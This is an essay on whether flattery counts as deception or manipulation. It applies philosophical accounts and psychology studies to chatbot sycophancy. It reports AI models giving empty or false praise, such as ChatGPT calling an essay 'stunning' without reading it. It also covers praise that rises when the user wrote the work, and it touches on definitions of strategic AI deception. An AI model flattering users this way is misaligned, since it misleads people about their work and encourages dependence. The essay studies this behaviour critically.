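Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give the definition least favourable to the view. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits subtle tricks of framing well. The Encyclopedia objects that people commonly count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation, though these are hard to miss. A defender of the definition could reply that people can notice flattery without noticing its effects. The writer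 may know that her chatbot praises everyone and not realize that its praise is why she has stopped showing her stories to a blunt friend. The definition would then cover many cases in which people see through the flattery, but not John's, since he knows how such remarks affect him.

On a much broader view, manipulation bypasses or undermines a person's reason. Lawrence Stern wrote of "subverting or by-passing" someone's rational or moral capacities, and Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Cohen lists flattering someone to soften his objections to a request among the many things this view covers. The view is too broad, because it also covers a customer who smiles at a clerk and a candidate who dresses well for an interview, who are both trying to influence someone without giving reasons. In Moti Gorin's more careful version, manipulation deliberately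 fails to track reasons, and this includes any use of means that do not track them reliably. Cohen objects that a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder would then be manipulative. If empty warmth is manipulative only in the sense that a pat on the shoulder is, the charge is not very serious.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure too mild to be coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced she needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Flattery seldom works like this, because it works mainly by making agreement pleasant. It can still involve some pressure, since refusing someone who has just been nice may feel rude, and John may not want to seem less clever than Dan has said he is. But most of these philosophers claim only that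 pressure is one form of manipulation, so flattery could be another.

Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation fits the case of Dan and John almost perfectly. Rudinow held that a person attempts to manipulate someone when he tries to influence that person's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Dan plays on what he takes to be a weakness in John, and he does not need to deceive him. But the definition leaves open what counts as a weakness. Most people want others to think well of them, and this wish probably benefits them, because it leads them to listen to criticism and keep their promises. If every ordinary wish counted as a weakness, anyone who asked a kind person for help would be manipulating her by playing on her wish to help.

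Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, tries to say more exactly what goes wrong. He describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers inside a person, each of which has ideal settings:

- Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the ones that are relevant to her situation.
- Desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do.
- Emotions should be appropriate to the situation, and they should make things stand out only as much as they matter.

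On this account, to manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from what the manipulator thinks is its ideal setting, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Every lie, including Smith's, is therefore manipulation. Noggle notes that playing on a person's emotions may be manipulative, and may succeed, even when she is well aware of it. Anne Barnhill defines manipulation similarly, but requires that the target actually fall short of the ideal, and in a way that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, not in her own interest. Praise that only cheered someone up would probably not meet Barnhill's definition.

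*Manipulation* (Noggle 2025) counts flattery among the ordinary forms of manipulation and combines these ideas into a simpler one, that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. The mistake can be a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or weakness of will, in which a person acts against her own judgment of what is best. Noggle added weakness of will to account for pressure. For example, a parent who buys a phone to stop the nagging may know that it is the wrong decision. Weakness of will also helps explain flattery, since John may think that he ought to stop doing Dan's work and then do it again.

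Cohen doubts that manipulation always involves a mistake. In the camping case, the other parent sensibly decides that going on the trip is better than disappointing the children, but Cohen still thinks the partner who called out to the children was manipulative. John might likewise decide that ten minutes of showing off are worth the trouble.

Cohen himself gives up on a strict definition. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, describes the essence of manipulation as treating others as if they were machines, which he calls mechanification. In the Encyclopedia's account of his theory, an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how strongly it shows certain features. These include an intention to operate the person like a machine, getting into her head, exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, effects that she does not want, and a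 departure from what people expect in the situation. No feature or set of features is both necessary and sufficient. Dan's remark is transparent to John, but it is aimed at a vulnerability that Dan has learned to use, so it is fairly manipulative. The drawback is that the theory provides no boundary between manipulation and ordinary charm, though Cohen does not think one exists.

The table applies these accounts to the four replies, on the assumption that they come from a human reader who wants the writer to like him and keep sending him stories, and that she sends him another story.

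| Account of manipulation | A: false praise | B: selective true praise | C: empty warmth | D: empty warmth, seen through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Yes, if she could not easily spot it | Yes, if she could not easily spot it | If she does not notice its effect | Only if she overlooks its effect on her |
| Non-rational influence (Stern, Raz) | So far as pleasure moves her, or the lie distorts her reasoning | So far as pleasure moves her, or she overlooks the plot | Yes | Yes |
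| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | Hardly | Hardly | Only if it would feel rude to stop | Only if it would feel rude to stop |
| Deception or playing on a weakness (Rudinow) | Yes | Yes, if he means to mislead her or plays on a weakness | If he takes her wish for approval to be a weakness | If he takes her wish for approval to be a weakness |
| Trickery (Noggle, Barnhill) | Yes, through a false belief | Yes, if it draws her attention away from the plot | If her pleasure counts for too much | If her pleasure counts for too much |
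| Induced mistake (Noggle) | Yes | Yes, if she overlooks the plot | If her pleasure counts for too much or she acts against her own judgment | If her pleasure counts for too much or she acts against her own judgment |
| Operating a person like a mechanism (Cohen) | To a fair degree | To a high degree, if he plans how she will misread it | To some degree | To a lesser degree, since she sees what he is doing |

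Only the broadest definition counts Reply D as manipulation without further conditions, and that definition also counts a pat on the shoulder. Under the trickery and mistake accounts, Reply D is manipulation only if the writer's pleasure leads her to decide badly.

### When pleasure in praise becomes a fault

The main difficulty for this view is explaining what is wrong with such flattery. Enjoying praise is not irrational, and someone who goes back to a chatbot because it is nice to her may be no more confused than someone who goes back to a café with a friendly waiter. Nor can the fault be simply that flattery works on the emotions. The Encyclopedia points out that graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative even when they tell smokers nothing new, and that people often argue about morality by asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end. Noggle gives the example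 of describing starving children vividly so that a listener will take their suffering as seriously as it deserves. He calls this non-rational persuasion, but not manipulation.

The best argument for this view comes from Noggle's idea that emotions should make things stand out only as much as they matter. In his example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel chose last time. Tonight Gretel wants Lebanese food, but Hansel wants Chinese and sulks. Gretel already knew what he wanted, so she learns nothing from the sulking and forms no false belief. Hansel is using her sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should when it is her turn to choose.

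Noggle's other example involves an entirely reasonable emotion. Jill is anxious because her employer may be about to lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the possible layoffs, hoping that she will be too worried to stand up to him. Jack is using her worry to settle a question that has nothing to do with her job.

Flattery can do the same with pleasure and pride. John may be right to be proud of his ability at maths. That ability is relevant to whether he could solve the problem, but it hardly shows that he should solve it when Dan could do it himself. If John decides to solve it out of pride, he has given his pride too much weight.

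Whether the writer makes a mistake depends on what she is deciding. If she only wants a pleasant chat, her enjoyment of the chatbot's warmth is a good reason to go back. But suppose she wants to improve her next story. She knows that she can learn nothing from the chatbot's praise and that a blunt friend would find the weak points, yet she shows the story to the chatbot because it makes her feel good. She has chosen her critic for pleasure, when by her own standards she should have chosen whoever could help her. This is weakness of will if she recognizes it at the time; if she doesn't think about it, she has simply given the pleasure too much weight. Neither case requires her to have a false belief about the chatbot or the story.

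The emotion itself may also be faulty. According to Noggle, happiness is appropriate in someone who wants something to be true and believes that it is true or likely. A writer who is proud of her story because of praise she considers worthless does not meet this standard, rather like someone who is afraid of a spider he knows to be harmless. This argument applies less widely, though, because her warmth towards the chatbot may not depend on any such belief. People grow fond of radio presenters who have never heard of them, and we do not usually think there is anything wrong with that.

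On this account, the same compliment can be manipulative from one person and harmless from another. Suppose a student is about to abandon a promising story because she can see only its faults. A tutor who reminds her how good the dialogue is may be appealing to her pride, but he is trying to correct her mistaken judgment. Another tutor might use the same words to sell her lessons he knows she does not need. Noggle would call only the second tutor manipulative, because he means to lead her away from good judgment. This seems right, and it explains how flattery can be manipulation when most praise is not.

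Cohen would deny that manipulation requires a fault in how the hearer decides. He describes a shrewd beggar who follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop. The father gives often to charity but would have walked past the beggar in the street. In the shop, he has his hand in his pocket, his children are watching, and the price of the chocolates makes him uncomfortable. He gives, and in doing so acts on his own values. Cohen considers this manipulation even though the beggar has not led him astray. By the same reasoning, Dan could manipulate John even if it was sensible for John to help.

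If Cohen is right, the main difficulty disappears, because flattery can be manipulation even when nothing is wrong with how the hearer decides. But this makes the charge of manipulation much weaker. Cohen counts many harmless social graces as manipulation and denies that manipulation is typically bad, so showing that a flatterer manipulates people in his sense is not yet much of a complaint. Noggle's account covers fewer cases, but in each of them it identifies something that the flatterer was trying to make go wrong for the hearer.

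This view requires a standard for how much a feeling should count. Noggle admits that there is no procedure for deciding this and that reasonable people disagree about which emotions are appropriate, so he relies on the influencer's own opinion. On his account, a child who sulks because he sincerely thinks he deserves more attention is not manipulating anyone, and neither is a gushing friend who sincerely thinks a writer should feel wonderful about her story. This standard gives no clear answer for a chatbot, which may have no opinion about how the writer should feel.

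Another option is to use the hearer's own standards. Noggle rejects this because people could then manipulate others without knowing it. That is a serious problem for deciding whom to blame, but less of one for finding out whether the hearer has decided badly. We could ask the writer beforehand what she wants from a reader, then see whether praise she says she ignores changes which reader she picks.

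Even by her own standards, a small departure may not be a mistake. Cohen argues that it is healthy to give way to other people somewhat more readily than the reasons strictly justify, because they may see things we miss and because we need to be able to trust them. A person who was never swayed by a kind word would be difficult to live with. This is a good defence of people who are a little too easily charmed by their friends, but a weaker one of the writer who gets reply D, because she already knows that the chatbot would have said the same about any story.

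## Whether a chatbot without intentions can manipulate by flattery

Human flatterers want something. The shop assistant wants a sale, Dan wants someone else to do his maths problem, and even an obsequious flatterer wants a friend. As far as anyone knows, a chatbot gains nothing by calling a weak story brilliant. If manipulation requires wanting something, perhaps a chatbot cannot manipulate anyone, and its praise is "flattery" only in a loose sense.

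### The case that a chatbot has no motive to flatter

The argument began when Batzner and colleagues objected that the word "sycophancy" assumes human motives. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive a model's answers. Reserving the word for studies that do would improve the research, but it would not show that a model has a motive, because people can see flattery where there is none. For example, a customer may suspect a shop assistant of flattery when the assistant sincerely likes the jacket.

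Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that it is incoherent to call language models sycophants. The word "sycophant" has meant a malicious accuser, a hypocrite and a flatterer, but always a person acting for a purpose, and language models have no interests and no conception of advantage. Germani and Spitale prefer "complacent", meaning that a model does not question what users tell it, because going along with them was the simplest way to score well in training. Researchers could measure complacency without guessing at motives, for example by counting how often a model accepts a false premise or volunteers a correction.

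"Complacent" describes agreement better than praise. A chatbot that accepts Sydney as the capital of Australia has failed to object to something, but a chatbot can also praise work that the user has said nothing about. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She sent ChatGPT a link to one of her essays, and it called the essay "stunning" without retrieving the text.

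Du and colleagues add several contrasts between human and AI sycophancy. Human flatterers adapt to their boss's personality, steer conversations towards topics that invite praise, and risk ridicule if colleagues overhear. Chatbots mostly react to what users say, apply the same tendencies to everyone, and usually flatter in private. They may also abandon a position as soon as a user objects. Du and colleagues attribute this behaviour to training data, training objectives and design choices, and say that AI systems lack intentions and conscious goals.

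Most of these contrasts concern how chatbots flatter, not whether they can manipulate. A clumsy courtier who pays everyone the same compliment, and takes it back when challenged, is still a flatterer. The relevant difference is that chatbots lack intentions, and its importance depends on how much intention manipulation requires.

### Recklessness and unconscious motives

Manipulation may require less intention than it seems to. According to *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, philosophers usually hold that a manipulator intends, consciously or not, to get someone to do something, and shows too little concern for that person as an agent. On this view, the manipulator does not have to intend any harm or mistake.

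The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two arguments for weakening the requirement of intent. Marcia Baron holds that manipulators need only aim to get someone to do what they want and be reckless about how they do it. A salesman who says whatever might close the sale, without caring whether it is fair, meets this condition even if he never set out to mislead anyone. Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware that they have such an aim.

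Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. The gifts look like an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne thinks Joan's gifts can be manipulative anyway, and that people can even behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Those who think manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but they would then find it hard to explain why we call small children manipulative, or people for whom manipulation has become a habit.

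Baron and Manne weaken the requirement of intention without removing it. The salesman still wants a sale, and Joan presumably wants attention. Recklessness also implies that someone could have taken care, so a falling branch cannot be reckless. A chatbot might resemble Joan if it has aims that it cannot report, but these arguments do not show that a chatbot with no aims can manipulate anyone.

### The responsibility of developers

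The companies that make chatbots do have aims, so they may be the ones manipulating users. The Encyclopedia describes a version of this idea in which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways. On this version, the company need not want its chatbot to flatter. This fits Baron's account well, because a company that wants people to keep using its chatbot, and trains it on their approval without checking what earns that approval, is rather like the reckless salesman.

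How much care a developer should take depends partly on what it could foresee. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release, but the company's standard tests did not reveal the problem. A developer that made the same mistake today would have less excuse, because OpenAI has since described what went wrong and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) warns that users' positive feedback can directly amplify sycophancy.

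Germani and Spitale distinguish three cases. Well-meaning developers may produce a complacent model by accident. Others may exploit a model's agreeableness because it keeps users comfortable and brings them back. In this scheme, only these developers are sycophants. Still others may train against complacency by rewarding corrections and penalizing uncritical agreement. An outsider cannot easily tell accidental complacency from deliberate exploitation, because the chatbot's words may be the same. Users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) disagreed about the cause of sycophancy. Some blamed the training process, others believed the company had built it in on purpose, and others thought users had collectively brought it about.

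Blaming developers does not fully answer the question, though. Suppose a company took every reasonable precaution and its chatbot still told the writer that her story about the two sisters was brilliant. On this account nobody has manipulated her, but she is as likely to send the story to a magazine as if the company had been careless. Such cases are realistic. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that systems may learn manipulative behaviour without their designers intending it, and that developers often train them to imitate human data. Plenty of human writing is flattery by people who wanted something. Responsibility is also spread out. Germani and Spitale note that developers, platform owners, deployers and regulators all affect how a model behaves, and that none of them fully controls the result.

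Carelessness therefore helps us decide whom to blame, but it is less useful for understanding what happened to the user. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, a 2022 chapter by the philosopher Michael Klenk, separates these two matters. Klenk argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, in the relevant sense, and that technology can manipulate people because it can enable injustice. To apply this to a flattered writer, we would have to identify the injustice. If she asked for an honest assessment and got empty praise, there is a fair case that she did not get what she was owed, but if she only wanted a chat, it is hard to see any injustice.

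Other philosophers loosen or replace the term "manipulation". The Encyclopedia cites Jessica Pepp and colleagues for the idea that manipulation in the full sense requires intent, but that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. It cites Sven Nyholm for the suggestion that technologies exert "manipulation-like" influences. Both approaches avoid implying that a chatbot has a mind, but they do not specify which influences are similar enough to manipulation, or whether those influences are bad for the same reasons as manipulation.

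### Klenk's indifference view

Klenk (2024) also offers an account of manipulation itself that does not have to rely on intentions. *Rethinking Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence aimed at a particular goal, where the aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. Someone who wants a friend to see a doctor and describes her worrying symptoms is trying to show her why she should go. A manipulator uses whatever works, which may include good arguments. In an example of Moti Gorin's, a politician reasons with voters only because she expects this to win the election.

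Klenk interprets a "goal" as a function, which need not be something that anyone has in mind. Some websites make it very hard to cancel a subscription, and this design has the function of keeping customers locked in, whether or not any particular employee intended that. YouTube's "watch next" system has the function of keeping people watching. It may offer a viewer an extremist video because such videos hold attention, regardless of whether the viewer has any reason to watch it.

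We can apply this test in three steps to a chatbot that a company has trained on users' ratings and that gives the writer reply A, which praises her whole story:

1. **Find the function of the influence.** Training made answers more common if they resembled answers that people rated highly. Pleasing people is therefore part of what the praise is for, even if nobody planned it.
2. **Find out why the model produces praise and not some other reply.** If the reason is that raters liked praise whether or not the work deserved it, showing the writer the merits of her story does not explain the reply.
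3. **Compare the reply with one that would reveal reasons.** Klenk suggests this kind of comparison as a first idea for applying his view. Such a reply would praise the dialogue and explain why the plot does not work. The difference between this and reply A is a sign of indifference.

Reply B, which praises only the dialogue, reveals a reason to be pleased with the story but omits the reason not to send it yet. Replies C and D are warm but empty, and reveal hardly any reasons. The writer sees through reply D, but this doesn't change the result, because the test concerns how the reply came about. Klenk's view thus explains how a chatbot could manipulate someone who is not deceived, without assuming that the chatbot has a motive.

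But the same ratings also produced the chatbot's good answers. If the chatbot gives the writer an excellent critique because raters like excellent critiques, it seems to be in the same position as Gorin's politician. Everything it produces would then be manipulative, including the correct answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Klenk recognizes that his view might count too much generative AI as manipulative.

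The best reply is probably that people sometimes rate an answer highly because it gives them good reasons. When they do, the model answers as it does partly because such answers reveal reasons. In the research on raters' choices, people preferred answers that matched their beliefs, but truthfulness also helped, which suggests that raters reward both agreement and good reasons. Indifference would then be a matter of degree and vary from one kind of answer to another.

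Researchers could estimate the degree by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a chatbot gives a story 8 out of 10 when the user says she wrote it and 6 when she says a stranger did, and repairing the plot raises the score by only half a point. The score would depend more on whose story it is than on whether the plot works. Existing evidence suggests a similar pattern. Stone and Stojnić cite earlier research in which many chatbots gave more positive feedback on work the user was invested in, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's praise depends only weakly on what users deserve. Poor judgment might explain why a model praises good and bad work alike, but not why it praises work more when the user wrote it.

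Klenk's view, like Gorin's definition, counts ordinary kindness such as a pat on the shoulder as manipulation. The view makes it plausible that chatbots can manipulate, but a further argument is needed to show that their empty warmth is serious.

### Tarsney's intention-free definitions

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024) defines deception and manipulation by what a system's words do to the person who reads them. He proposes these definitions for use in stricter standards than we apply to humans. He leaves mental states out because there is no agreement on whether AI systems have them, and because a system that can talk people into buying a harmful product is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head".

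Tarsney compares people's actual beliefs and choices with those they would endorse under what he calls semi-ideal conditions. A person is in these conditions if she has been shown all the publicly available information that is relevant and has had enough time to think about it. His definitions are then:

- A statement is *deceptive* about a question if it tends to leave a person's beliefs further from the ones she would endorse in those conditions.
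- A statement is *manipulative* if it tends to make her choose something that, in those conditions, she would consider worse than what she would otherwise have done.

In both cases, the person is judging what would be appropriate in her actual circumstances. Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions. He wants conditions that researchers could actually put people in, or nearly so, and he does not want developers or regulators to decide what everyone ought to believe. A chatbot that hid a vaccine's side effects to make people rightly confident in the vaccine would count as deceptive if they would have wanted to consider those side effects.

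Suppose the writer thinks there is a 50% chance her plot works, but would put it at 20% after reading about plotting and rereading her story at leisure. Reply A raises her estimate to 80%. This is deceptive because it moves her from 30 percentage points above her considered view to 60 points above it. A more despondent writer with the same considered view might start at 5%, and the same reply might raise her estimate to 30%. Its words are just as false, but it doesn't deceive her because it moves her closer to her considered view, from 15 points below it to 10 points above.

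Whether a reply is manipulative depends on what the writer who receives it does. Reply A is manipulative if it causes the first writer to send off a story she would otherwise have revised, and if on reflection she would consider sending it the worse option. The table applies the definitions to all four replies.

| Reply | Deceptive on Tarsney's definition? | Manipulative on Tarsney's definition? |
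|---|---|---|
| A: false praise | Yes, if it makes her more confident in the plot than she would be on reflection | Yes, if she sends the story when on reflection she would rather revise it |
| B: selective true praise | Yes, if she takes silence about the plot for approval | Yes, on the same condition as A |
| C: empty warmth | Hardly about the story, perhaps about the chatbot's interest in her | Yes, if it draws her away from a critic she would prefer on reflection |
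| D: empty warmth, seen through | No, if it leaves her beliefs as they were | Yes, on the same condition as C |

Reply D can therefore be manipulative without being deceptive, even though no one intended anything and the writer knows what the chatbot is like. Tarsney does not require manipulation to be covert, because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what they are for. But if the writer would still be happy on reflection to have spent an evening with the chatbot, reply D is not manipulative. Noggle's account led to the same conclusion, but Tarsney's relies on the writer's own considered judgment and does not need the chatbot to have an opinion about how she should feel.

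The definitions are harder to apply to a short story than to a medical question. The writer's story is unpublished, so the publicly available information consists mostly of general advice and other people's fiction. She might read all of it and still love her plot. Reply A would then not deceive her on Tarsney's definition, even if an editor would think the story was bad. Testing a model directly would also be difficult, because researchers would have to compare what people believe before they read its answers, after they read them, and after long study. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model.

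A more basic objection is that the definitions count innocent errors as deception. By Tarsney's standard, a chatbot that gives the wrong time for a train deceives the passenger. Berger, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues that such behavioural definitions do not match what people ordinarily mean by strategic deception, and that they include simple, less dangerous forms. He proposes a definition based on "generalized" beliefs and desires, which are any internal states that guide behaviour as beliefs and desires do. Even a thermostat has very limited ones. A system strategically deceives someone if it behaves as it does because it has a generalized belief that something is false and a generalized desire that the other person believe it.

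Flattery might not meet Berger's definition even if a chatbot has such states. The model might represent the plot as broken, but training on ratings rewards answers that please people, regardless of what they end up believing. A false belief about the plot could be a side effect rather than something the system is steering towards. Berger wants to identify systems that might be scheming, whereas Tarsney wants to protect people from misleading content. Tarsney's approach is more useful to a writer deciding whether to trust a chatbot's praise, but his definitions do not establish that the chatbot manipulates her in the ordinary sense of the word.

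### Flattery without anything to communicate

Stone and Stojnić deny that chatbots have intentions to communicate and still condemn their flattery as manipulation. They start from a tradition that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, in which a speaker who means something intends to affect the hearer's mind, partly by getting the hearer to recognize that intention. They give several reasons to doubt that chatbots do this:

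- Communication involves trying to get a particular thought across, but a reward model scores pieces of text. It may favour certain words whatever they mean. A user might ask whether the capital is Canberra or Sydney and add that he thinks it is Sydney. A system with a preference for the word "yes" could answer, "Yes, it's Canberra."
- Intending something involves a commitment that limits what one goes on to consider. It is not clear that choosing high-scoring text involves any such commitment.
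- Reward models reflect the combined preferences of many raters, not the beliefs of the person who is reading the answer.

Some philosophers, such as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, disagree and regard chatbots as full cognitive agents. Stone and Stojnić think we can understand what chatbots produce without settling whether they are agents, because words keep their ordinary meaning whatever the speaker has in mind. A person who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has uttered a false sentence. Likewise, "It's a stunning piece" is meaningful when ChatGPT produces it, but Stone and Stojnić would not accept it as true, because they do not think a chatbot makes aesthetic judgments.

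They then imagine a more advanced chatbot that could judge writing and really did find Guinzburg's essay stunning. They say that over-the-top flattery would still never be good, "even if true", and call it "an inherently manipulative device" because it leads users to overestimate the tool and use it compulsively. They compare it with other designs that keep people hooked, such as slot machines and like counts on social media. In Guinzburg's conversation, ChatGPT called her essays "already a fantastic spread" and offered to write a paragraph for her letter to an agent, although she had not asked for help with writing.

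This argument bases the charge of manipulation on the product's effects on its users, so it applies even if the chatbot intends nothing. It would also apply to reply B, in which all the praise is true. But "inherently" is too strong. If flattery is a problem because it makes people overestimate and overuse a tool, whether a given compliment is manipulative depends on whether it tends to have those effects. Stone and Stojnić support their claim with one vivid conversation and some comparisons with other technologies, which make it plausible but do not measure these effects. The claim would be easier to defend if it were about a design that uses praise to keep people talking. Such a design would be manipulative on Klenk's view because of its function, and on Tarsney's if users would not endorse the time they spend.

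### Why lying is harder to ascribe

It is harder to show that a chatbot lies than that it manipulates. The standard definition of lying requires both a belief and an intention, and even Sorensen's requires the speaker to assert something they do not believe. Stone and Stojnić distinguish what a sentence means from what a speaker means, and a chatbot's sentence may have a meaning without the chatbot meaning anything by it. The sentence in reply A that calls the plot brilliant may therefore be false without the chatbot having asserted it, in which case the chatbot did not lie, just as the person who said "rats" did not.

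By contrast, Klenk's and Tarsney's accounts of manipulation require neither a belief nor an assertion. One could object that this comparison is unfair, because they have loosened the concept of manipulation and someone could loosen the concept of lying in the same way, with Berger's generalized beliefs as a natural starting point. In 2024, Tarsney thought that researchers might agree within a few years on how to identify a language model's beliefs, although desires and intentions looked significantly harder. If researchers could show that a model represented the plot as broken while praising it, there would be a reasonable case for calling reply A a lie in an extended sense.

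That extension would not cover much more. Even a loosely defined lie needs a statement that conflicts with what the speaker takes to be true, and a chatbot could give the writer reply B, C or D without ever producing a sentence that conflicts with its own internal states.

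## Whether flattery works on people who see through it

The deception and manipulation views differ on whether flattery can work on a person who knows she is being flattered. If flattery must be believed to work, as Eylon and Heyd hold, it should fail once she knows why the flatterer is praising her. If it can work through her wish for approval alone, it should sometimes succeed anyway, as it did with John and the maths problem. Psychologists have studied such cases since the 1960s, first with people and later with computers.

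A person can see through praise and still form a false belief from it. She may know that a salesman wants her money and still conclude that he likes her, or that she must have good taste if he mentioned it. So an experiment in which flattery works on people who see through it is clear evidence for the manipulation view only if it rules out such beliefs.

### The ingratiator's dilemma

People have the most reason to flatter when they badly need something, but this is also when others are most likely to suspect them. Edward Jones, who wrote a 1964 book on ingratiation, called this the ingratiator's dilemma.

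Suppose half of a manager's staff admire her presentations, and 80% of these admirers tell her so in any given week. Of the other half of the staff, 10% praise her presentations in an ordinary week, but 60% do in the week before she decides on promotions. The share of compliments that are sincere then falls from 8 out of 9 in an ordinary week to 4 out of 7 in the week before promotions. If the manager knows this, she will give compliments less weight that week, when her staff most want them to count.

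According to Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, onlookers easily recognize flattery of a superior because the flatterer's dependence on that person alerts them to a possible motive. Nothing in a conversation with a chatbot similarly alerts users to what the company behind it may gain from pleasing them.

It is less clear how much suspicion weakens flattery. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis, found that ingratiation slightly improved ratings of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on liking for the ingratiator. The effects varied with the tactic, how transparent it seemed, whether the person judging was its target or an onlooker, and whether the ingratiator was dealing with a superior, an equal or a subordinate.

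Eylon and Heyd hold that fully transparent flattery does not have its intended effect, and that praise also fails as flattery if the hearer takes it for mere politeness. They cite Gordon for the first claim, but the passage they cite is on the fourth page of a seventeen-page article, so it probably describes what psychologists expected and not what Gordon found. He found that transparency makes a difference, but flattery could still have a weaker effect on people who see through it. Transparent flattery may also be clumsier, and people might dislike it for that reason.

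The stronger effect on liking fits the manipulation view fairly well, since a manager can grow fond of an employee without thinking better of his work. But she may be fond of him because she wrongly believes he admires her. To decide between these explanations, we need to know what the flattered person believes.

### Why people judge their own flatterers kindly

People tend to judge someone who flatters them more kindly than onlookers do. The social psychologist Roos Vonk, who studied this difference in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), attributes it to vanity. People enjoy hearing good things about themselves, so they have little desire to examine the flatterer's motives. In *Ingratiation*, Vonk adds that flatterers are often unaware of what they are doing. Both people may then think they simply get on well.

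If Vonk is right, flattery usually works because its target does not see through it. This supports the deception view for ordinary cases, though the target helps to deceive herself. It does not show what happens when she recognizes the motive.

Another possible explanation of the difference is that praise sounds more accurate to the person receiving it because she already has a high opinion of herself. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* points out that most people consider themselves better-than-average drivers. Someone who thinks she dresses well may take a compliment on her clothes as a plain statement of fact, even if an onlooker finds it absurd. She would then be making an honest mistake that has nothing to do with wanting to hear good things.

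Another explanation is that onlookers are too harsh. The marketing researchers Chan and Sengupta, in *Observing flattery*, argue that people who overhear a compliment automatically compare themselves with the person receiving it, and so react negatively even when the compliment seems sincere. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST 2016), apparently sincere praise produced an envy that made onlookers want to improve themselves, whereas insincere praise produced a more hostile envy. Both kinds were frustrating, and onlookers ended up disliking the flatterer and the person he had flattered. This dislike appeared in their automatic reactions but not in their considered opinions. The envy could also help the flatterer, because people who had watched a salesperson flatter someone else were more willing to buy a stylish but expensive product.

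Envy can affect how onlookers judge a flatterer, so their judgment is not a neutral standard for how far flattery has misled someone. Researchers could reduce this effect by choosing onlookers who do not care about the quality being praised. For example, people with no interest in singing could watch a singer receive a compliment. If the singer still judged the flatterer more kindly than these onlookers did, envy could not fully explain the difference.

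### A flattering leaflet from a shop

Earlier experiments by the same two researchers, published in 2010 as *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, come closer to reply D, the empty warmth that the writer sees through. Participants read a department store leaflet that complimented their fashion sense. Scientific American reports that they overwhelmingly recognized the compliment as flattery with an ulterior motive.

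The researchers suspected that people could hold two attitudes to the store at once. Their considered attitude takes the store's motive into account. Their automatic attitude comes from the pleasure of being complimented and may persist after they have dismissed the compliment.

To tell the two attitudes apart, the researchers gave some participants five seconds to answer each question and others as long as they liked. According to HKUST (2010), the hurried participants rated the leaflet far more favourably and thought the store more sincere. Automatic attitudes were also better than considered ones at predicting how likely people said they were to shop at the store or join its club.

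In another experiment, participants could choose a coupon for the flattering store or one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. The researchers proposed that after three days people's considered attitudes came to mind less easily, so their automatic attitudes had more influence on the choice.

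These samples may have been small. According to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, one of the studies had 55 participants, all students. If the coupon experiment had been the same size and had divided its participants equally, the 26-point difference would have had a margin of error of about 24 points, so the real difference could have been anything from 2 points to 50.

The researchers also tested whether bad news about the store would change the two attitudes. When participants learned that the store had high prices and a limited range of clothes, their considered opinion of it fell but their automatic attitude did not.

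Finally, the researchers asked some participants to write about a trait they valued in themselves and others to write about one they wanted to change. Flattery had less effect on the automatic attitudes of people who had written about a good trait, and more effect on the attitudes of those who had criticized themselves. This is some evidence that the leaflet appealed to vanity, or at least to a need for reassurance. If it had worked only because people already thought well of themselves, reminding them of a good trait should not have weakened its effect. But the trait did not have to be their taste in clothes, so the exercise may not have changed how accurate the compliment seemed.

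The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* uses this research to advise marketers to compliment even customers they hardly know. The results are less helpful for deciding whether flattery needs a false belief. The participants who had to hurry believed the store was more sincere, even if they would have stopped believing it after a few more seconds. Some may also have seen why the store was complimenting them and still thought they had good taste.

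The pleasant feeling could still depend on that second belief, even though it survived the bad news about the store. High prices are no evidence against a customer's good taste, so someone who had come to believe in her own taste would have had no reason to change her mind.

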